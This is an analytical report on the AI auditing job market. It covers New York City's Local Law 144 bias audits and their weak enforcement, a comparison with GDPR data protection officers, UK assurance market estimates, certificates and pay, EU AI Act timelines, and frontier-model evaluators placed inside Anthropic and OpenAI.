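The City Council passed the law in November 2021, to take effect on 1 January 2023. DCWP postponed enforcement to 15 April, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Updates Proposed Rules & Announces Public Hearing* (2023). It postponed enforcement again, to 5 July, after two rounds of public comment on its rules.

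### How an auditor measures bias

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who go forward. The auditor then compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. For tools that only give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

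The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. DCWP's worked example has 23 ratios, few enough for one small spreadsheet. Some are based on very few people. The tool in the example selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as Native American women do here.

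US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law therefore creates work for people who measure bias but doesn't require anyone to pay for reducing it.

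### What researchers found on employers' websites

The first systematic check came a few months after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

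| Employers | Number checked | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Just under 5% of the employers had published an audit, and only 11 had published both an audit and a notice. The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than shop or warehouse work. It could also overstate how common audits were, because Wright and colleagues drew it from a list that included employers whose audits they had already found. But the students missed some documents, including two audits that the researchers learned of only when employers replied to their emails.

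None of this shows that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or might give the tool's score too little weight to need an audit. It might have paid for an audit and kept it private, or never have heard of the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart because they can't see how an employer makes its decisions. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

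There were 14 audits among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city. That would be full compliance if the law applied to only 14 of them, but 7% compliance if it applied to 200.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which suggests that many employers had decided they were exempt. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, which complies with the law and requires no audit.

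Employers also have a reason not to publish their audit results. A low impact ratio on a company's website could help a rejected candidate sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. This may be because the tools produced few large disparities, or because employers with worse results did not publish them.

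The later count by Gerchick and colleagues is the best measure of the market's size. They searched for hundreds of hours and collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, because one report can test several tools or types of job. The reports came from 31 organisations, including some software vendors that the law doesn't require to publish audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted a report.

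The market also doesn't seem to have been growing. Of the 44 reports, 25 were from 2023 and 19 from 2024. A yearly duty should give auditors repeat business, but only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024. Some employers may have stopped using the tool or renewed their audits after the search ended.

### Weak enforcement and the changes in 2026

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025. In December that year, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" after auditing it for the period from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's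 staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Candidates were also unlikely to complain, because they rarely know how much weight an employer gives to a score. An employer that skipped its audit therefore faced little risk of a penalty. If the chance of receiving the maximum fine of $547,000 is 1% a year, the expected cost is only about $5,500 a year.

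The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group, told employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DCI sells these audits and would gain from stronger enforcement.

DCWP has had a more aggressive leader in 2026, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities. Levine's plan for regulating AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list the hiring tools they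 use, but it gave at least as much attention to pricing and subscriptions, so it is unclear how much of the department's new capacity will go to bias audits. If employers start to expect inspections, the number of published audits should rise within a year or so.

### Who did the audits, and how much work there was

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 17 practitioners and experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Some carried out audits and wrote the reports. Others prepared a company's data beforehand, advised it on reducing bias, or certified that someone else had done an audit properly. They included lawyers, software engineers, social statisticians and occupational psychologists. Several refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor shouldn't also give advice.

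Getting the data took much more effort than the arithmetic. The law requires employers to have the audit, but the vendor often holds the records, and vendors worried about revealing trade secrets. Some employers had never collected candidates' sex or ethnicity and concluded that their tools couldn't be biased. One had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split because the US population is split roughly that way. One auditor described the clients' reactions as "the stages of grief".

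A good auditor could spend weeks on these problems, but the law allowed auditors to do much less. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of reports used test data instead of records of real candidates, and in at least one the auditor had generated the candidates' scores at random. Several employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue contained identical results, which suggests they shared one analysis. The rules allow employers to share an audit based on pooled data if each employer contributes its own records or has never used the tool.

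The audits supported few businesses. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of the reports, or about nine, and BABL AI produced 16%, or about seven. The other eight auditors produced roughly 19 reports between them, an average of little more than two each in 16 months.

No one appears to have published how long an audit takes, so the number of jobs can only be estimated roughly. Forty-four published reports in 16 months is 33 a year. If each took one person 30 working days, they would occupy 4.5 people full time, assuming 220 working days a year. At 100 days each, they would occupy 15. Even if there were ten unpublished audits for every published one, the total would be about 50 to 165 people.

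Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed said that broader advice on responsible AI paid better than an audit, which a client might buy once a year or only once. For them, the law was mainly a way to meet clients. One told companies that the law was a "golden opportunity" to change how they used AI. The management consultancies that audit companies under other laws were not doing these audits at the time, perhaps because they saw too little money in them or were wary of a new and disputed standard.

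### Data protection officers as a comparison

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, had a much larger effect on the number of people with a compliance role. It requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises the organisation on the law, checks that it complies and deals with the regulator. Almost every public authority needs one. So does any company whose main activities involve monitoring people on a large scale or handling large amounts of sensitive data, such as health records.

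In 2016 the IAPP forecast that the GDPR would require at least 28,000 data protection officers in Europe and the United States. Later that year it raised the forecast to 75,000 by including the rest of the world. In 2019 it estimated that 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered an officer. That is almost 18 times the first forecast, which also covered the United States.

However, the forecast was for the number of posts, while the later estimate was for the number of organisations. The GDPR lets a group of companies share one officer, and an outside contractor can serve many clients. France's data protection authority reported in late 2018 that about 32,000 organisations had appointed an officer but only about 15,000 people held the role. At the same ratio, the 500,000 registrations would represent about 234,000 people.

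Many of these people already had the job or did it alongside another one. Germany had required data protection officers at many companies for decades before the GDPR. The regulation allows an officer to have other duties, so a small company could give the title to its lawyer or office manager if this created no conflict of interest. If the average registration involved slightly more than one day of work a month, the 500,000 registrations would equal about 28,000 full-time jobs, the number in the original forecast.

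The number of registrations that led to new full-time jobs is unknown. It must be far below 500,000, but it is very likely much larger than the number of jobs Local Law 144 produced. If only one in ten of the French officers had a new full-time job, that would still be 1,500 jobs in one country within months. Size explains part of the difference, because the GDPR covers far more people and activities than a city's rules on hiring software. The design of the two laws explains some of the rest.

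| | Local Law 144 | GDPR rule on data protection officers |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Employers that give a tool's output enough weight | Most public authorities, and companies with certain large-scale uses of data |
| What the law requires | A yearly audit | A named officer at all times |
| Can organisations share? | Yes, with pooled data | Yes, within a group or through a contractor |
| Does the regulator get a list? | No | Yes, organisations must report the officer's contact details |
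| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation per day | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### What makes a mandate create jobs

The number of full-time auditors that a law like New York's can support depends on a few quantities:

full-time jobs = employers covered × share that comply × audits per employer per year × days per audit / 220

The next table uses invented figures and changes one of them at a time, keeping the earlier changes.

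| Case | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|
| 5,000 employers covered, 10% comply, five share each audit, 30 days per audit | 14 |
| 80% comply | 109 |
| Each employer needs its own audit | 545 |
| Software cuts the work to 3 days per audit | 55 |

The law needs to be clear about whom it covers, because employers won't comply if they don't think it applies to them. During the public comments on New York's rules, hiring platforms and software vendors pushed for a narrower definition of the tools, while civil society groups warned that the phrase "substantially assist" would let employers exempt themselves. A law that applied to every employer using software to rank candidates would give auditors more clients and make it easier for inspectors to tell who is covered. The GDPR also has vague terms, such as "large scale", but it has clearer ones too, such as "public authority", which a town council would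 struggle to dispute applies to it.

Enforcement affects the share that comply, and it depends on whether the regulator can identify those that haven't. DCWP keeps no public register of audits, so someone has to search employers' websites one at a time. A European regulator can compare its list of officers with a list of hospitals or local authorities and write to those without an officer.

An audit ends when the auditor delivers the report, whereas an officer in a named post is there all year to notice new problems and ask for staff or money to deal with them. But naming a post guarantees only that someone holds the title. If the work takes a day a month, most employers will give it to an existing employee, much as companies have done with AI governance.

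The amount of work per audit may be the easiest quantity to reduce, because New York's formulas are the same for every employer and so are easy to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to help employers meet the law's requirements. Someone would still have to persuade reluctant vendors to hand over their records, which is some of the slowest work. A law that also required auditors to examine how recruiters use the scores, or to return after the employer had fixed a problem, would take more of their time.

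## The AI auditor as an occupation: employers, certificates and pay

Too few people work on New York City's bias audits to support a profession, but AI auditors also inspect banks' models, certify companies' procedures and test frontier models. Career guides describe a fast-growing occupation with salaries well above $100,000. The evidence for this is weak, consisting mainly of a UK market estimate from early 2024, a hiring report by a seller of certificates, and salary ranges that partly cover other jobs.

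### Who employs AI auditors

| Employer | Examples | What the auditor mainly examines |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit department | Morgan Stanley | The company's own AI systems and controls |
| Large accounting firm | Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC | Clients' AI systems and controls |
| Specialist firm | Holistic AI, BABL AI | A particular tool, often for bias |
| Certification body | BSI | Whether an organisation or system meets a published standard |
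| Evaluator of frontier models | METR, Apollo Research | What a model can do and whether people can control it |

*AI Auditor*, a career guide from Tech Jacks Solutions, describes a typical company audit. The auditor lists the AI systems in use, rates their risks, checks the training data for hidden bias and compares the model's error rates for different groups of people. The auditor next examines the controls, such as who may change the model and when a person must review its output, then reports any problems and later returns to see whether the company has fixed them.

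Employers often add AI auditing to an existing job, as they do with AI governance. Many entry-level positions are still titled "IT auditor", according to Tech Jacks Solutions. At banks, the work overlaps with that of model validators, who check that statistical models are sound.

"AI auditor" can also mean someone who uses AI to examine a company's accounts or operations, whereas the auditors in the table examine the AI itself. The recruitment firm Robert Half uses the title this way, for someone who automates audits to find anomalies and risks. A count of advertisements for "AI auditors" could easily include both jobs.

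Organisations with their own technical staff are less likely to buy audits. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) is based on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers. One intelligence organisation had developed its own review process and used outside tools only for a few specialist tests. The police, however, paid the National Physical Laboratory to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. Audit work can therefore fall to a government department, an outside supplier or a subcontractor.

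### The UK government's estimate of the market

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has published the most detailed official figures. Its *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employed 12,572 people and produced £1.01 billion of gross value added. Gross value added is the value of firms' output minus the goods and services they buy to produce it, so their revenue must have been higher.

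| Type of supplier | Firms | Share of assurance workforce | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 | 96%, together with AI developers | 12,070 |
| AI developers | 225 | | |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 4%, together with in-house adopters | 500 |
| In-house adopters | 33 | | |

The 12,572 must be an estimate of how many people work on assurance, not of everyone these firms employ, because otherwise the diversified firms and in-house adopters would average about two staff each. If the large accounting firms are among the diversified suppliers, as seems likely, they had few people working on assurance at the time.

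At most 84 of the 524 firms do only assurance, and probably fewer, because DSIT called a firm specialised if assurance was "part of their core offering". These 84 firms produced £360 million of the gross value added. If their staff were as productive as those at the other firms, at about £80,000 per person, they employed about 4,500 people, or 53 each. That average is high for a group DSIT describes as mostly very small, small and medium-sized businesses, so a few larger firms may account for much of the total.

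Most of the other 8,000 people probably worked at AI developers. DSIT's report doesn't explain how the estimate separated assurance from the rest of a developer's work. An engineer who tests their employer's product isn't an independent auditor. The estimate covers advice, training and software as well as audits, and it leaves out universities and non-profits. It is therefore a poor guide to the number of AI auditors, who could be a small minority of the 12,572.

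DSIT treats the number of specialised firms as evidence of rapid growth, because a 2023 government study found only 17. A new industry could grow fivefold in about a year or two, but the 2023 study covered the whole AI sector, and a search specifically for assurance companies would probably find more of them.

The data are now almost three years old. DSIT commissioned the estimate from the consultancy Frontier Economics, which summarises the work in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*. A £159,725 contract listed on the government procurement site Contracts Finder (2023) appears to be for this study and ran from November 2023 to March 2024.

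Later publications repeat the estimate without a new count. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives 524 firms, but also says that the 2024 research identified 161 "UK-based assurance firms". The smaller number may exclude foreign companies that sell in the UK, though DSIT doesn't explain the difference. Karner and colleagues used the £1.01 billion figure in January 2026, and the trade association techUK quoted it in June, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step*.

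Only the forecast has changed. Frontier projected gross value added of £6.53 billion by 2035 if the market kept growing as it had over the previous five years. DSIT's roadmap raised this to £18.8 billion, provided the UK removes barriers to AI use. Neither forecast is evidence of current hiring. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, the first requires growth of about 18% a year and the second about 30%.

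The roadmap contains some direct evidence of a shortage. Assurance firms, especially small ones, told DSIT that they were struggling to attract and keep people with the right mix of skills. However, DSIT gives no vacancy numbers or salaries, so it's unclear whether these people are scarce or whether small firms can't match what other employers pay.

### A hiring report from a seller of certificates

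The Global Skill Development Council's *AI Risk & Compliance Jobs Report* (2026) is based on 1,217 job advertisements, excluding duplicates, collected from LinkedIn, Indeed and ZipRecruiter between October 2025 and January 2026. It reports growth of 187% in a year and a median base salary of $148,000.

A single count of open jobs can't show annual growth. The council would need another count from a year earlier, made with the same websites, search terms and rules for removing duplicates. Growth of 187% would mean about 424 jobs a year earlier (1,217/2.87), but the council publishes no earlier count. It may have older data, since it compares the share of remote jobs with the share in 2024. But if it searched for more job titles the second time, the total would have risen even without more hiring.

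Ladders found about 300 well-paid AI ethics postings a month in 2026, almost the same number as the council, and calculated growth of 36%. Their definitions differ, so this doesn't disprove the 187% figure, but Ladders compared the same months of both years.

The council also has a financial interest in the results. It sells an AI compliance officer certificate and advertises it on seven of the report's ten pages. Three of the advertisements say that the offer or enrolment ends in 48 hours, although the report is annual. A 90-day plan for job seekers sets aside a month for earning a certificate.

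According to the report's summary, 68% of postings ask for some kind of AI governance certificate. An advertisement on the next page changes this finding in a way that helps sell the council's own certificate, calling it "the credential 68% of postings now explicitly request". The report contains no count of postings that name the council's certificate.

Even the first version of the claim is hard to believe. Yener and colleagues found only 16 mentions of the IAPP's AI governance certificate in 1,143 privacy job postings. Employers probably ask for such certificates more often when hiring for AI risk jobs, but a rise from about 1% to 68% would be extraordinary.

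Other parts of the report also raise doubts. The council says it ranked 50 employers by their number of postings, but its list starts with ten financial companies, then ten technology companies, then ten consultancies. A ranking by postings would be very unlikely to group employers by industry like this. The report also claims that senior AI compliance officers earn 18–26% more than other senior compliance officers and refers readers to its salary page, but that page has no figures for other compliance officers.

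The report's sample of auditor jobs is small. "AI Audit Lead" makes up 8% of the postings, or about 97, with a median salary of $172,000. If these postings stated pay as often as those in the *Pay and Beyond* study, only about 35 included a salary. The council says it "triangulated" its salary data but doesn't explain how. The $172,000 is at best a rough figure for a senior job and doesn't indicate what most AI auditors earn.

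### Certificates for AI auditors

ISACA launched a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) in May 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions describes it as the first specifically for AI auditors. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours. The questions are split almost equally between AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit tools and techniques.

Candidates for the AAIA must already have an audit or accounting qualification, such as ISACA's CISA certificate for IT auditors, which requires five years' experience. AAIA holders are therefore already established in their careers and would probably earn more than the average auditor even if employers ignored the certificate. This would make any effect on pay difficult to measure.

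Other auditors train to assess organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The "lead auditor" course takes five days and costs $1,500–$3,500 with the exam. It teaches people to check whether an organisation has suitable procedures, such as those for assessing risks and assigning responsibility. Testing whether a model is biased or dangerous requires different skills. Tech Jacks Solutions doesn't say how many people hold either qualification.

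There is little evidence that employers require certificates in AI auditing. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that CISA is by far the most common certificate in AI auditor advertisements, but gives no numbers. A profile on another careers website, also titled *AI Auditor*, says that no single qualification dominates the field. An employer that asks for CISA may simply want an experienced IT auditor who can learn about AI.

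UK employers seem to rely more on their own training. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, studied the skills that AI auditors need. They found that assurance firms trained auditors themselves because few courses had practical value and the relevant ones were expensive. They also found no clear route into the job.

The quality of the existing certificates is hard to judge too. According to DSIT's roadmap, none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national body that checks whether certifiers are competent. In 2025, UKAS was running a pilot to accredit organisations that certify others to ISO/IEC 42001.

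The UK government wants to turn AI assurance into a recognised profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and reports the argument that professional standards could help. DSIT promised a consortium to write a code of ethics and define the necessary skills, and techUK's *One year on* (2026) says that BCS, the professional body for IT, now chairs it. In June 2026 techUK wrote that the field still had no agreed skills framework, clear career path or professional body. Employers therefore can't yet assume that an "AI auditor" has any particular training.

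### What AI auditors earn

A guide from Tech Jacks Solutions gives a "U.S. median" of $130,000–$188,000 for AI auditors. A median is a single number, so this must be some other kind of range. The guide cites its own table of jobs, the IAPP's salary report and the job site ZipRecruiter, but the figures it quotes from the last two don't match the range. It quotes an IAPP average of $182,000 for AI governance staff who hold the IAPP's AIGP certificate, most of whom may not be auditors, and a ZipRecruiter range of $84,000–$200,000 for remote AI auditor jobs.

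The guide also gives much lower salaries for the same title. In its list of career steps, an "AI Auditor" earns $70,000–$95,000 and a "Senior AI Auditor" earns $95,000–$130,000. Only managers and those above them earn more than $130,000, so the headline range seems to describe managers and other senior staff. The second careers website lists $95,000–$160,000 for an "AI Bias Auditor".

The next table compares the midpoints of Tech Jacks Solutions' pay ranges with Robert Half's public 2025 figures for internal auditors in general. IT auditors, who usually earn somewhat more, would be the best comparison because many AI auditors come from that job.

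| AI audit job | Midpoint | Closest internal audit job | Midpoint of starting salaries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Auditor | $82,500 | Internal auditor, 1–3 years' experience | $84,750 | −3% |
| Senior AI Auditor | $112,500 | Senior internal auditor | $103,250 | +9% |
| AI Audit Manager | $155,000 | Manager of internal audit | $131,750 | +18% |
| Director of AI Assurance | $205,000 | Director of internal audit | $199,000 | +3% |

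AI auditors seem to earn from slightly less to 18% more than other internal auditors of the same rank. The gap with IT auditors is probably smaller. These comparisons are rough because the AI figures come from a career guide with unclear sources, while the figures for other auditors are starting salaries from Robert Half.

The pay premium for AI auditors depends heavily on which audit rank they are compared with. The Global Skill Development Council's salary figure for an AI Audit Lead, $172,000, is 67% more than a senior internal auditor earns, 31% more than an audit manager earns and 14% less than an audit director earns. A lead might be equivalent to either a senior auditor or a manager, so the premium could be 67% or 31%.

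### European rules and American bills

Writers on AI auditing often expect the European Union's AI Act to create much of the future work. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or decide who gets credit. The council's hiring report cites these requirements as a reason for companies to hire in 2026, but the EU has since postponed them. The European Parliament approved the change on 16 June (Council of the EU, 2026), and the amending regulation is dated 8 July (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

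The new dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules on outside assessors come from the European Commission's *Article 43*, which still shows the text from before the 2026 amendments.

| High-risk system | Rules apply from | Does it need an outside assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | 2 December 2027 | Yes, unless the provider fully applies official European standards |
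| Other listed uses, including hiring, credit and education | 2 December 2027 | No, the provider assesses its own system |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | If the law on that product requires one |

Most of the uses listed in the Act therefore don't require an independent audit. The careers profile that says the Act creates "mandatory third-party audit obligations" gives employment and credit systems as examples, but providers of those systems assess themselves. These providers will still have to document and test their products, which could create work for compliance staff, engineers and consultants. But a company can give much of that work to existing staff.

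The Act could create more work for outside assessors of biometric systems than lawmakers intended. Providers can avoid an outside assessment only if they apply the relevant European standards, and the standards bodies have missed two deadlines for writing them. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. If the others are still missing in December 2027, providers of biometric systems will need an outside assessor. For systems used by the police or immigration authorities, that assessor will be a public regulator rather than a private firm.

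Medical devices are probably the most dependable source of private audit work. Many already need approval from a notified body, an organisation authorised by a government to check products before they go on sale. Team-NB, which represents notified bodies for medical devices, expects they may need a new authorisation to assess AI, and the process might not start until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to authorise them and check the products. Notified bodies may therefore have to hire or train staff quickly, but it's too early to know how many people they would need.

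US proposals to regulate frontier AI would mainly create work for evaluators in or near government. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which was law in early December. Each would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

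A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let evaluators work without a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Such a law could increase demand for evaluations without creating a recognised profession or giving auditors a reason to earn a particular certificate.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't make them hire any.

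### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside their companies in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to government examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

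OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works on an agreed set of questions and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information before publication and ask for a delay.

These arrangements could make evaluations much more informative, because outsiders often lack the access they need to judge a developer's safety claims. The arrangements' effect on employment is tiny. Six people are about a sixth of the 35 staff METR had in August. If each of OpenAI's four assessors also sent six people, which is only a guess, the total at both companies would be 30, and some of them would be doing their existing jobs in a new place.

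The arrangements are also weak evidence of what developers will pay for. METR accepts no money from AI companies, so its donors cover the salaries of the six people at Anthropic. If more developers gave METR access, that would create jobs only if donors or governments paid for extra staff.

Governments also employ few people for this work. The EU has had the power to demand access to frontier models since 2 August 2026, but the unit that evaluates them has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. METR has 35 staff, and McAleese counted 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025. These counts add up to about 120 people at three of the best-known evaluators.
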